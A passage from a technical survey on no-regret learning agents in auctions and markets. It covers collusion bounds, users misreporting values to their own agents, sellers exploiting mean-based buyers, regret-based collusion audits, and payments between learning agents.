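Two examples show why the condition matters. Suppose the probability of a value below $v$ is $v^2$, so that high values are common. The equilibrium bid is then $2v/3$, and even a bidder certain to win at that price would earn only $v/3$. If both bidders instead bid zero, each would win half the time and earn $v/2$ on average. Now suppose the probability is $\sqrt v$, so that low values are common. The equilibrium bid is then only $v/3$, and a bidder certain to win at that price would earn $2v/3$, which is more than the $v/2$ from both bidding zero.

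Bidders cannot all bid zero in every auction, because a slightly higher bid would then always win. But they can vary their common bid, as in the example with four pairs. For some non-concave distributions, Ahunbay and Bichler construct Bayesian CCEs of this kind, in which bidders with high values coordinate on low bids. So a seller who knows only that the bidders have low regret cannot rule out collusion in a first-price auction.

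Ahunbay and Bichler also computed bounds on how far any Bayesian CCE can be from equilibrium in two-bidder auctions with up to 21 possible values and bids. In the all-pay auction, the bound shrank roughly in proportion to the step size for every distribution they tried. In the first-price auction, this happened only when the cumulative distribution was concave. It appeared to happen for the uniform distribution too, which is concave but not strictly so.

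Other properties of the agents can rule out collusion where low regret alone does not. Feng and colleagues show that two mean-based bidders with uniform values learn to bid about half their value if they first explore for long enough. In *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026) study agents that use projected gradient ascent separately for each value. They extend the semicoarse correlated equilibrium, which describes what such learners can reach when payoffs are fixed, to auctions in which values vary.

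The new equilibrium set lies between the Bayesian correlated equilibria and the Bayesian CCEs. Bürgermeister and colleagues used linear programmes to calculate its size with finer and finer steps for values and bids. In many cases the set shrank towards the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, even for some non-concave distributions where the set of Bayesian CCEs stays large. This would explain why gradient learners usually end up near equilibrium in experiments. However, the calculations cover only particular distributions, and nobody has yet proved that simultaneous gradient learners converge in first-price auctions generally.

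### When nobody knows what the item is worth

In some auctions the item has the same value for every bidder, but the bidders have only partial information about that value. Companies bidding for an oil field, for example, may have different geological data. Zhang (2024), in *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond*, asks how much revenue a seller can count on in this setting. The seller knows how likely each value is, but not what the bidders know. The bidders have low regret only against fixed bids that ignore their information.

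Zhang's simplest example has two bidders and an item worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both bidders know the value and bid a third of it. Each earns 1/6 on average, as does the seller. A bidder who always bid slightly above 1/3 would win every auction, but would pay that price even when the item was worthless. That bidder would earn just under $1/2-1/3=1/6$, so neither bidder has any regret. A bidder could do much better by using its information and bidding slightly above 1/3 only when the item is worth 1.

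Zhang proves that in a first-price auction, there is always a worst case for the seller in which all bidders make the same bid. The proof replaces varied bids with a common bid no higher than the highest of them, without changing the average payoff from any fixed bid. The price falls, so the bidders earn more and their regret falls. In this worst case, the bidders bid zero when the item's value is below some threshold, and above it their common bid rises with the value.

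The revenue guarantee is positive unless the item's value is certain, but it can be small. Solving Zhang's conditions for the two-value example gives a worst-case revenue of about 0.04, compared with an average item value of 0.5. The two-value case is also the worst for a seller who knows only the average and maximum value, so with two bidders the guarantee is about 0.04 for any common value between 0 and 1 that averages 0.5.

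The guarantee rises with the number of bidders, $N$. It is always lower than the guarantee for bidders who make full use of their information, which Bergemann, Brooks and Morris calculated in 2017. But the difference shrinks in proportion to $(\log N)/N$, so it matters most in small auctions.

A second-price auction offers no such guarantee. One bidder can bid the maximum possible value in every round while the others bid zero. That bidder wins and pays nothing, and any rival who outbid it would pay at least as much as the item could possibly be worth, so no bidder regrets its bid. In a first-price auction, the winner would have to pay its own high bid, so it would regret not bidding less.

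## Is a low-regret agent the best agent to send?

A user who sends a low-regret agent into a market knows that no fixed action would have done much better against the other agents' actions. But the others might have acted differently if the user's agent had. A user choosing an agent wants to know how much each candidate would earn once the others have reacted to it, and by that standard a low-regret agent can do badly.

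A small game from Kolumbus and Nisan's work on manipulating agents shows the difference. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 3 |
| **Bottom** | 2 | 4 |

The column player earns 1 more from Right than from Left when the row player chooses Top, and 1 more from Left when the row player chooses Bottom.

Bottom always gives the row player 1 more than Top, so a low-regret agent soon plays Bottom almost every round. The column player's agent then learns to play Left, and the row player earns 2. Suppose the row player instead sends an agent that ignores its payoffs and plays Top slightly more than half the time. Right is now the column player's best response, and the row player averages about 3.5. This agent has regret of about 0.5, because Bottom would have earned 4 in every round if the column player had kept playing Right. But if the row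 player had switched to Bottom, the column player would have gone back to Left, and the row player would have earned 2.

No other commitment would earn the row player more than about 3.5. This is therefore its Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, when the other player best-responds.

### Regret that allows for reactions

Policy regret takes the opponent's reactions into account. In the game above, always playing Top would have earned 3, since the column player would have learned to play Right. The agent that plays Bottom therefore has policy regret of 1 relative to always playing Top, although its external regret is zero.

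*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to turn this idea into something an algorithm can minimise. The first versions of policy regret assumed that a round's payoff depends only on the last few actions. But in a game, a single early defection can affect play for much longer, because it changes the opponent's next move, which changes the learner's next move, and so on. Zinkevich's response regret (2005) allows strategies to depend on the whole history, but storing them takes memory that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. A 2018 version of policy regret for games compares the learner only with fixed actions and assumes that opponents hardly react to recent rounds.

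Liu and colleagues propose repeated policy regret, whose benchmark can react to the history and change slowly over time. In their motivating example, a prisoner's dilemma, two agents playing tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move) earn 0.6 each per round, compared with 0.2 each if both always defect. The tit-for-tat agents' repeated policy regret vanishes even though their external regret never does.

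No algorithm can achieve low repeated policy regret against every opponent. An opponent might be generous for ever if the learner's first move is A and hostile for ever if it is B, or the other way round. The learner cannot know which, and a wrong first move lowers its payoff in every later round. Liu and colleagues prove that, for low regret to be possible, the benchmark must change slowly and both the benchmark and the opponents must have imperfect memories. They define imperfect memory using a number $\gamma$ below 1. If two histories share the same last $L$ rounds, the ratio of the probabilities of any action after each must lie between $1-\gamma^{L+1}$ and its reciprocal.

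This condition can be very restrictive. One of their algorithms, a form of gradient descent, requires $\gamma\le 1/8$ with two players. Setting $L=0$ shows that the entire history can then reduce an action's probability by at most an eighth. The closest an opponent could come to tit-for-tat is to cooperate 53 per cent of the time after the learner cooperates and 47 per cent after it defects. The algorithm also minimises a weaker quantity, which considers changes to one round at a time. Another of their algorithms can handle much stronger reactions, but only if the opponents change their strategies slowly and every player sometimes acts at random.

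### Misreporting to one's own agent

Most users cannot redesign their agents, but they can choose what to tell them. Kolumbus and Nisan describe this choice as a meta-game. Each user enters a parameter, such as a value or a cost, and the agents then play many rounds as if all the parameters were true. A user's payoff in the meta-game is the average payoff from this play, calculated with the user's true parameter. (Users might also instruct their agents to pay each other, but here they choose only what to report.)

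In the game above, the row user could report a payoff of 5 instead of 1 for Top and Left. Bottom is then no longer dominant in the reported game. In that game's only CCE, the row agent plays Top half the time and the column agent plays Left a quarter of the time, so the row user's true payoff rises from 2 to 3. As the reported payoff grows, the frequency with which the column agent plays Left approaches zero, and the row user's true payoff approaches 3.5.

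The column user can respond by also misreporting, claiming that Left is almost as good as Right against Top. The agents then play Top and Right nearly all the time. The row user earns about 3 and the column user about 4. Both are better off than if they had told the truth.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove a general version of the first step. Their result covers two-player dominance-solvable games that have only one CCE and in which some player's Stackelberg value is higher than its equilibrium payoff. If users can misreport enough of their payoffs, that player gains by misreporting when the other user is truthful. For example, when the Stackelberg strategy is a single action, the user reports payoffs that make this action dominant, and the other agent learns to best-respond to it. The result requires a single CCE because games with several CCEs, such as the earlier three-action game, have no single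 truthful payoff to improve on.

### Two firms that understate their costs

Misreporting does not always benefit both users. Kolumbus and Nisan's second example is a Cournot market, where low-regret agents reach the equilibrium on average. Two firms have a cost of 1/2 per unit, and the price is 1 minus total output. If the firms report costs $x_1$ and $x_2$, firm 1's agent ends up producing $(1+x_2-2x_1)/3$, firm 2's agent does the same with the roles reversed, and the price is $(1+x_1+x_2)/3$. Firm 1's true profit is therefore

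$$\frac{1+x_2-2x_1}{3}\left(\frac{1+x_1+x_2}{3}-\frac12\right),$$

which is highest when $x_1=(2-x_2)/4$.

If both firms are truthful, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. But firm 1's best reply to a truthful rival is to report a cost of 3/8. Its agent then produces 1/4, which is more than would maximise firm 1's profit at its true cost if the rival's output stayed the same. The rival's agent reacts by cutting its output from 1/6 to 1/8. Firm 1's profit rises to 1/32 and its rival's falls to 1/64. Both outputs are the same as if firm 1 could commit to a quantity first.

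When both firms reason this way, each reports 2/5, the only number that is a best reply to itself. Each agent then produces 1/5, the price falls from 2/3 to 3/5, and each firm earns 1/50. The table shows firm 1's profit, multiplied by 1,000.

| | Firm 2 reports 1/2 (true) | Firm 2 reports 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 reports 1/2 (true)** | 27.8 | 17.8 |
| **Firm 1 reports 2/5** | 31.1 | 20.0 |

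The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by understating its cost, whatever the other reports. But if both understate, both do worse than if neither had, and their customers pay less.

This also matters for methods that infer costs or values from behaviour. An analyst who looked for the cost at which each firm has the least regret would find 2/5, with zero regret, because the agents minimise regret for the costs that their users reported, which need not be the true costs.

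### Misreporting in auctions

In a single second-price auction, no bidder can gain by misreporting its value to the auctioneer, but Kolumbus and Nisan show that users can gain by misreporting their values to their own agents. Suppose one user values the item at 0.4 and the other, who is truthful, values it at 0.5. If the first user is truthful too, its agent almost always loses. If the first user reports a value of 1 instead, the two agents behave like those of the advertisers with values of 1 and 0.5. The first user's agent wins almost every auction and, when both agents use multiplicative weights, pays about 0.27 on average. The first user then earns about 0.13 per auction instead of nothing, even though the other user values the item more.

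In the equilibria that Kolumbus and Nisan find for this meta-game, the user with the higher value exaggerates it as much as possible and wins. The other user can report anything up to a limit slightly below twice the winner's true value. Above that limit the winner would lose money, because the price is a little over half of the other user's report.

In a first-price auction, truthful reports are best for both users, up to a small error from the spacing of the bids. If the play of mean-based agents converges, the user with the higher report wins and pays about the lower report, so the users face a second-price auction in reports. A user with a value of 0.4 who reported 1 against a rival's 0.5 would win and pay about 0.5, losing 0.1 each time. Under-reporting would not help either, because a user's report affects whether the user wins but not the price. Learning agents therefore reverse the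 usual advice to bidders, since it is best for users to tell the truth in the first-price auction, while they may want to lie in the second-price auction.

This argument for truthful reports fails when there is more than one item. In the two-slot auction from the previous section, known as a generalised first-price auction, each user values the first slot at 1 and the second at 0.5, so the slots are worth 1.5 in total. The seller's share of this total depends on how the users and agents behave:

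| | Seller's share |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of a single auction | 33% |
| Learning agents, truthful reports | 31% |
| Learning agents, equilibrium of the meta-game | 11% |

In the equilibrium of the meta-game, one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other under-reports. Kolumbus and Nisan do not have a full proof for this auction, but their formulas closely match their simulations. If the lower report is $w$, the under-reporting user's agent bids $w(1-\ln 2)$ on average, or about 0.17 when $w=0.54$. The exaggerating user's agent takes the top slot at this price, and the other agent gets the second slot almost for free, so the seller's income is about 0.17 out of 1.5, or 11 per cent. The exaggerating user earns about 0.83 and the under-reporting user about 0.5, which is roughly what that user would have earned if both had been truthful.

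### A seller who knows how the buyer learns

Misreporting to one's own agent influences other agents indirectly, but an opponent who knows how an agent learns can influence it directly. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) study a seller facing a single buyer who uses a mean-based agent. The buyer's value changes from round to round, and the agent keeps a separate record for each value.

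In their example, the value is 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. The best fixed price earns the seller 0.25 per round. Now suppose the agent can bid only 0 or 1, and the seller gives the item to anyone who bids 1. In the first half of the rounds the item is free, and in the second half it costs 1.

- When the value is 1, the agent bids 1 throughout, because it never loses by doing so.
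- When the value is 1/2, bidding 1 gains 1/2 per round in the first half and loses 1/2 per round in the second. The total stays positive until the very end, so the agent keeps paying 1 for something worth 1/2.
- When the value is 1/4, bidding 1 first gains 1/4 per round and then loses 3/4, so the agent stops after two thirds of the rounds.

The seller earns 1/3 per round on average. The agent has no regret, since at each value it did at least as well as either fixed bid would have. With a larger set of bids and carefully timed free periods, Braverman and colleagues' seller can take almost all of the buyer's average value of 1/2. The same auction works for every distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers.

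Such a scheme lures the agent into bidding above its value. If the agent never does so, the seller can still beat the best fixed price, but cannot always take the agent's full value. In the example, the seller can set a minimum bid of 1/2 for the first third of the rounds and 1/4 afterwards, and charge winners their own bids. When the value is 1, the agent profits from bidding 1/2 early on, and the total payoff from bidding 1/4 does not catch up until the last round. The agent therefore pays 1/2 to the end, and the seller earns about 0.29 per round.

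When the value was 1/2, the agent would have done better to copy its own behaviour for a value of 1/4 and stop buying after two thirds of the rounds. Braverman and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm that also keeps its regret low against this kind of alternative. The seller can then do no better in the long run than to charge the best fixed price.

### Beating the Stackelberg value

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies the same question for games in general. One player, the optimiser, knows the game and faces a no-regret learner. Under mild assumptions, the optimiser can always earn close to its Stackelberg value by playing its Stackelberg strategy in every round, because the learner learns to best-respond to that fixed strategy. Against a mean-based learner, the optimiser can sometimes earn much more.

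The following game is a version of their example. The optimiser's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants the learner to play Right against Bottom. But if the optimiser commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle, and the optimiser loses 2. If the optimiser commits to Bottom half the time or less, no response gives it more than 0 on average, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

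Suppose instead that the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The table shows the total each of the learner's actions would have earned so far, and what a learner who follows these totals does next.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – |

Middle would be the best response in every round after round 500, but the learner doesn't play it before the game ends because it did badly in the early rounds. The optimiser earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 over the whole game. A real mean-based learner switches more gradually, but this makes little difference if the game is long enough.

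The learner's total payoff is 0, as high as any fixed action would have earned, so it has no external regret. But replacing Right with Middle would have gained 1 in each of the 450 rounds, so its swap regret is 0.45 per round.

To exploit a learner in this way, the optimiser has to know the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) gives two games that differ only in those payoffs. For every strategy the optimiser can use, some no-regret algorithm keeps the optimiser well below its Stackelberg value in one of the two games. An optimiser who knows something about the learner's updating rule can sometimes work out the payoffs from the learner's behaviour.

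### What low swap regret protects

Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove that, in the long run, no opponent can earn more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with vanishing swap regret. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Let $\alpha$ be the opponent's average play in the rounds where the learner played some action $b$. Because the learner has low swap regret, $b$ was close to a best response to $\alpha$. The Stackelberg value is the most the opponent can earn from any strategy paired with a best response to it, so the opponent cannot have averaged much more than that in these rounds. The same holds for each of the learner's other actions, and hence for all the rounds together.

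A learner with low swap regret can still let the optimiser earn much more than its Stackelberg value. Hartline gives a game in which the optimiser always plays Up. The learner earns 0 from Left and a small amount $\epsilon$ from Right, while the optimiser earns 1 from Left and 0 from Right. The optimiser's Stackelberg value is 0. If $\epsilon=0.01$ and the learner plays Left half the time, the learner's swap regret is only 0.005, but the optimiser earns 0.5. Low swap regret protects the learner from exploitation only when the regret is small compared with the differences in payoff between the learner's actions.

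Even zero swap regret does not protect a buyer whose value never changes. In *Robust Learning with Private Information*, Okumura (2026) considers a seller who does not know this value at first. The seller tries several prices, infers the value from how often the agent buys, and then charges slightly less than the value for the rest of the game. This leaves the buyer with almost nothing, whichever standard no-regret algorithm the agent uses. Capping the seller's payoff at the Stackelberg value does not help, because a seller who knew the buyer's value would commit to a price just below it, which makes the Stackelberg value equal to the buyer's whole value.

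Okumura's own algorithm first tries every action on a schedule that does not depend on the buyer's value, and records the terms on offer. It then learns which action is best, but stops buying for good if the terms later differ from that record, so a revenue-maximising seller gains nothing by raising prices later. Suppose the seller thinks the buyer's value is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6. A seller who had to choose one price in advance would charge 0.5, so a buyer with a value of 1 would keep 0.5 per round. Okumura's algorithm guarantees the buyer at least this much in the long run, without knowing the seller's beliefs. It also learns at close to the best possible rate when the seller's policy is fixed.

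Protection from exploitation has a drawback too, because a player who avoids swap regret gives up the chance to lead. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, consider a meta-game in which users choose algorithms. If both choose algorithms with vanishing swap regret, play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Either user could instead commit to its Stackelberg strategy and earn its Stackelberg value, the most it can earn against an opponent with vanishing swap regret. The original choices are therefore stable only if both users already earn their Stackelberg values. Brown and colleagues prove that this is impossible in almost all games without a pure Nash equilibrium, so at least one user gains by switching. Zero-sum games are an exception because committing first brings no advantage in them.

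A pure equilibrium does not guarantee stability either. The game at the start of this section has one, at Bottom and Left, but the row player can raise its payoff from 2 to about 3.5 by committing. Brown and colleagues also find games in which a player facing a no-swap-regret opponent never does worse, and sometimes does better, by aiming only for low external regret rather than no swap regret.

### Regret as a test for collusion

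Users want agents that take rivals' reactions into account, but a regulator may want to stop sellers from using them. Agents that anticipate a price war can keep prices high without any explicit instruction to collude. Hartline describes an audit, developed with Long and Zhang in 2024, that uses only a seller's data. It counts the seller as competitive if the seller's swap regret vanishes. Any seller can meet this standard with a known algorithm, whatever its rivals do. If all sellers meet it, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium of the single-round game, which in simple price competition means competitive prices.

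External regret would be a weaker test. An earlier example showed that two sellers can have zero external regret at an average price of 0.74 when costs are zero and the highest price is 1. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) rejects external regret as a standard because it does not exclude some collusive outcomes even when neither seller has private information.

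The regulator cannot observe a seller's costs, so it assumes the cost that makes the seller's regret smallest, as Nekipelov and colleagues did for the values of advertisers on Bing. It must also estimate how much the seller would have sold at other prices, which it can do only if the seller tries every price from time to time. Suppose there are $k$ possible prices up to a maximum of $\bar p$, and the seller tries each with probability at least $\alpha$. The test passes sellers with regret of at most $r$ and fails those with regret above $2r$, with probability $1-\delta$, after a number of rounds of order

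$$\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{\alpha\, r}\right)^{2}\ln\frac{k}{\delta}.$$

With ten prices up to 1, $\alpha=0.01$, $r=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about two billion rounds, ignoring constants. The 2025 paper relaxes some of the assumptions, including the minimum rate of exploration.

The audit also lets some high prices through because it gives sellers the benefit of the doubt about costs. Suppose two sellers with zero costs both settle on a price of 0.5 and split the market. Either seller could have nearly doubled its profit by undercutting the other by 0.01. But if the regulator assumes that their costs are 0.48, undercutting would have gained nothing, and both appear to have no regret. In simulations with Q-learning sellers, Hartline, Wang and Zhang found that the audit can miss high prices in this way.

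### High prices without threats

Economists usually reserve "collusion" for schemes in which firms reward each other for high prices and punish price cuts. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, show that prices can be high even when neither seller threatens the other. One seller uses any no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimiser, draws its price from a fixed distribution, so it never reacts to its rival. If the optimiser earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn at least a constant fraction of the monopoly profit. The fraction in the theorems is small, but numerical results suggest that prices are at least $2/e$ (about 74 per cent) of the monopoly price.

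A short calculation shows how prices can get that high. Suppose the optimiser draws its price from the distribution in the earlier example of two sellers with zero regret. As before, any fixed price between $1/e$ and 1 earns the learner $1/e$. A tiny change to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The optimiser then sells whenever its own price is lower than that. Its price has density $1/(ep^2)$ below 1, so it earns

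$$\int_{1/e}^{1}p\cdot\frac{1}{e\,p^{2}}\,dp=\frac1e.$$

Each seller earns about $1/e \approx 0.37$ per round, and customers pay 0.74 on average. If the learner has vanishing swap regret, neither user can gain by changing its algorithm, because the learner is best-responding to a fixed distribution and the optimiser is already earning its Stackelberg value of $1/e$.

So one seller having low swap regret is not enough to make prices competitive. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices do become competitive in this simple market when both sellers are mean-based, though the proof may not carry over to more complicated markets.

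Hartline, Wang and Zhang reply that the purpose of their audit is to exclude high prices, whatever causes them, and that the optimiser would fail it. The optimiser does fail in this example. The learner's price is always just below 1, so the optimiser could have slightly undercut it every time and earned almost 1 instead of 0.37. The optimiser's regret is about 0.63 if the regulator knows that costs are zero, and at least about 0.26 whatever cost the regulator assumes. The learner passes the audit, although it earns as much from the high prices as the optimiser does.

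## What happens when learning agents can pay each other?

If agents can hold money, one agent can pay another for playing a particular action. This gives users a more direct way to influence other agents than misreporting to their own agent. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) examines when users would want their agents to make such payments and who gains when they do.

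In their model, each user first chooses a payment policy, a standing instruction that fixes how much its agent pays each other agent after every combination of actions. Write $p_{ij}(s)$ for what agent $i$ pays agent $j$ after the combination $s$. It must lie between 0 and a large cap $M$. The agents then play the stage game for many rounds. In each round, agent $i$'s payoff is its payoff in the stage game plus what it receives, minus what it pays:

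$$v_i(s)=u_i(s)+\sum_{j\ne i}\big[p_{ji}(s)-p_{ij}(s)\big].$$

Each agent runs a no-regret algorithm on these adjusted payoffs. Users care about the long-run average of the same payoffs, so they bear the full cost of any payments their agents make. Choosing a payment policy is therefore a move in a meta-game between users, called the payment-policy game. Kolumbus and colleagues call a stage game stable if no user gains by being the first to offer payments, whichever no-regret agents the users have.

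### Paying an opponent to cooperate

Here is a version of their opening example, a lopsided prisoner's dilemma. User 1's payoff comes first.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Defecting is dominant for both agents, so without payments both learn to defect and each user earns 1/3. Now suppose that user 1's agent pays 0.34 whenever agent 2 cooperates. The agents then face a different game:

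| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 0.327, 1.007 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 1.66, 0.34 | 0.333, 0.333 |

Agent 2 now does slightly better by cooperating, whatever agent 1 does. It learns to cooperate while agent 1 keeps defecting, and the users earn 1.66 and 0.34. As the premium over 1/3 shrinks, these payoffs approach 5/3 and 1/3.

Both agents still have low regret, but only if their payoffs include the payments. An observer who knew the actions and the original payoffs but not the payments would calculate that agent 2 earned nothing and could have earned 1/3 per round by defecting.

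User 2 could likewise pay agent 1 to cooperate, which would leave user 2 with about 2/3. User 1 can prevent this by also promising to pay user 2 the maximum, $M$, whenever agent 1 cooperates. This promise works as a fine on agent 1. Refunding the fine would use up everything the cap allows user 2 to pay, leaving nothing for a bribe. The result is an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, in which neither user could gain more than a small amount $\epsilon$ by changing its policy.

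In another equilibrium the roles are reversed, so user 2 pays and agent 1 cooperates. The users then earn 1 in total instead of 2, which is still more than the 2/3 they earn without payments. In symmetric prisoner's dilemmas, equilibria of this kind always reach at least half of the best possible total. In asymmetric games they can fall far short of it, because the wrong user may end up paying.

### Second price: a free item for a trifle

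In a second-price auction, low regret allows any average price between zero and the second-highest value. Payments let the user with the highest value, $v_1$, pick the price it likes best. With $n$ bidders, its policy has two parts:

- When its agent bids exactly $v_1$, it pays $\epsilon/(n-1)$ to each rival that bids zero.
- When its agent bids anything else, it pays $M/(n-1)$ to every rival.

The second part is again a fine on the user's own agent, and it makes $v_1$ the strictly dominant bid. Once agent 1 always bids $v_1$, no rival can profit by winning, and a rival earns something only by bidding zero. So the rivals learn to bid zero, and agent 1 wins every auction at a price of zero. User 1 earns $v_1-\epsilon$, and the seller's average revenue goes to zero.

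Without payments, the multiplicative-weights agents of the advertisers with values of 1 and 0.5 settled on a price of about 0.27. A payment of 0.01 would save user 1 nearly all of that, but the saving could take a long time to appear. A rival with regret of 0.001 can forgo the payment in up to 10 per cent of auctions, and its bids in those auctions could still cost user 1 as much as 0.05 when averaged over all auctions. A larger payment speeds up the learning but costs more in every round.

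The rivals have little to gain from paying agent 1 to bid less. With three or more bidders, a rival would have to refund almost all of $M$ while receiving only its share of the fine, which would cost it more than the item is worth. With two bidders, the rival can afford a full refund because it receives the whole fine, but it still gains little. Each time agent 1 loses, it would have earned at least $v_1-v_2$ by bidding $v_1$, provided that agent 2 never bids above its own value. In the auctions agent 1 wins, bidding $v_1$ would have cost it at most $\epsilon$ more. Low regret therefore means that agent 1 loses at most a fraction of about $\epsilon/(v_1-v_2)$ of the auctions, or 2 per cent in the example.

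This result holds for any number of bidders and any no-regret agents, as long as one user has the highest value. But it shows only that such an equilibrium exists, and there can be worse ones. If there are at least three bidders and agents may bid above their values, even the user with the lowest value could be the payer. That user would fix its agent's bid above everyone's value and pay the others a small amount to bid zero. The others could not afford to refund the fine, so the item would go to the wrong bidder at a price of zero.

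### First price: a bribe that has to compete

A small bribe is not enough in a first-price auction. If user 1 used a fine to fix its agent's bid at some $b$ below 0.5, agent 2 could outbid it and earn almost $0.5-b$, so user 1 would have to offer agent 2 that much to stay out. For any such $b$, the bid and the bribe add up to 0.5, the same amount user 1 pays without a bribe.

Kolumbus and colleagues find a policy that does better because it leaves both agents guessing. User 1 pays an amount $\eta$ whenever agent 2 bids zero, and does not restrict its own agent. Let $F_1(x)$ and $G_2(x)$ be the shares of auctions in which agents 1 and 2 bid at most $x$. In the Nash equilibrium of the resulting game, each agent must be indifferent between all the bids it uses. For agent 2, a bid of zero earns $\eta$, so every other bid must earn the same:

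$$F_1(x)\,(v_2-x)=\eta .$$

No bid goes above $v_2-\eta$. With that bid agent 1 always wins, earning $v_1-v_2+\eta$ before the bribe. Its other bids must match this, so

$$G_2(x)\,(v_1-x)=v_1-v_2+\eta .$$

Setting $x=0$ shows how often agent 2 bids zero and collects the bribe. Subtracting the average bribe leaves user 1 with

$$v_1-v_2+\frac{\eta\,(v_2-\eta)}{v_1},$$

which is largest at $\eta=v_2/2$. User 1 then earns $v_1-v_2+v_2^2/(4v_1)$ and user 2 earns $v_2/2$. For values of 1 and 0.5, the bribe is 0.25 and the averages per auction are:

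| | Without payments | With the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| User 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Seller | 0.5 | 0.098 |
| Total welfare | 1 | 0.910 |

Agent 2 bids zero in 75 per cent of the auctions and wins 18 per cent of them. Welfare falls by 18 per cent of the 0.5 difference between the values, or about 0.09. This is close to the worst case, since the loss is never more than 9 per cent for any pair of values. The seller loses 0.40 per auction. User 1 designed the arrangement, but user 2 gains four times as much from it.

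These figures describe a Nash equilibrium between the agents. Low regret alone does not lead to one, so the agents also have to be mean-based. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that if the play of two such agents converges, each agent's bids have the distribution above and the users earn the amounts in the table, although the two agents' bids may be correlated. In simulations of 100,000 auctions with multiplicative weights, the bids and winning frequencies matched the prediction. If both values are 1 and the bribe is $1/e$, the bids have the same distribution as in the lowest-revenue CCE of the ordinary first-price auction, but user 1 would prefer a bribe of 1/2.

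The table also does not show an equilibrium between the users, because user 2 might want to answer with a policy of its own. What the theorem says about the users' equilibria is weaker. In any equilibrium with two bidders, user 1 must earn at least 0.5625, since it could always refund whatever user 2 pays and offer the bribe instead. User 2 earns something as well. The seller therefore receives less than $1-0.5625=0.4375$, which is lower than 0.5 but well above 0.098. (The refund and the bribe together must also stay under the cap.)

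With more than two bidders, the theorem says only that user 1 gains by offering payments. The gain can be very small. If a third bidder has a value of $v_3$, agent 2 must keep bidding at least $v_3$ to shut it out, and user 1's best possible gain from such a bribe falls to

$$\frac{(v_2-v_3)^2}{4\,(v_1-v_3)}.$$

Adding a third advertiser with a value of 0.4 cuts the gain from 0.0625 to about 0.004, and no winning bid is below 0.4. So one additional serious bidder gives the seller a good deal of protection in a first-price auction, whereas additional bidders did not help at all in the second-price auction.

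### When is it worth paying?

The same reasoning applies to games in general. Suppose that without payments the agents' play settles on some distribution $x$, and that user $i$ would prefer a particular combination of actions $y$. It can hold its own agent to $y$ with a fine, which costs nothing in the long run because the agent learns to avoid it. For every other agent $j$, write $u_j^{BR}(y)$ for the most that $j$ could earn while the others play $y$. User $i$ has to make up the difference between this and what $j$ earns at $y$, so the long-run cost per round is

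$$\text{cost}_i(y)=\sum_{j\neq i}\big[u_j^{BR}(y)-u_j(y)\big],$$

plus an arbitrarily small premium. User $i$ can also promise large payments after other combinations, so that playing $y$ becomes dominant for everyone. These promises cost little because the agents soon stop playing the other combinations. (An outside payer would have to pay more, since it would need to compensate agent $i$ too.)

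User $i$ gains if $u_i(y)-\text{cost}_i(y)$ is more than $u_i(x)$. Let $w$ be the total payoff of all users. Rearranging the condition gives

$$w(y)-w(x)\;>\;\sum_{j\neq i}\big[u_j^{BR}(y)-u_j(x)\big].$$

Kolumbus and colleagues call each term on the right the comparative regret of user $j$. Unlike ordinary regret, it compares what a user earned with the most it could have earned if the others had played $y$. The payer's profit is the gain in total payoff minus everyone else's comparative regret.

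In the prisoner's dilemma, user 1 pays to have agent 1 defect and agent 2 cooperate, which raises the total from 2/3 to 2. User 2 can earn at most 1/3 against defection, the same as before, so its comparative regret is zero and user 1 keeps the whole gain of 4/3. Mutual cooperation would raise the total by 2/3, but user 2 could then earn 1 by defecting, so its comparative regret would also be 2/3 and user 1 would gain nothing.

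If the combination with the highest total payoff is a Nash equilibrium, nobody needs compensation for playing it. At any outcome with a lower total, some user earns less than they would at this equilibrium, so that user will offer payments to bring it about. By the same argument, a game is unstable if any of its coarse correlated equilibria has a lower total than its best pure Nash equilibrium. This last result is limited, because a game counts as unstable if users would start paying with at least one set of no-regret agents, and the proof uses agents constructed to reach the bad equilibrium. Multiplicative-weights agents might reach the good equilibrium without payments.

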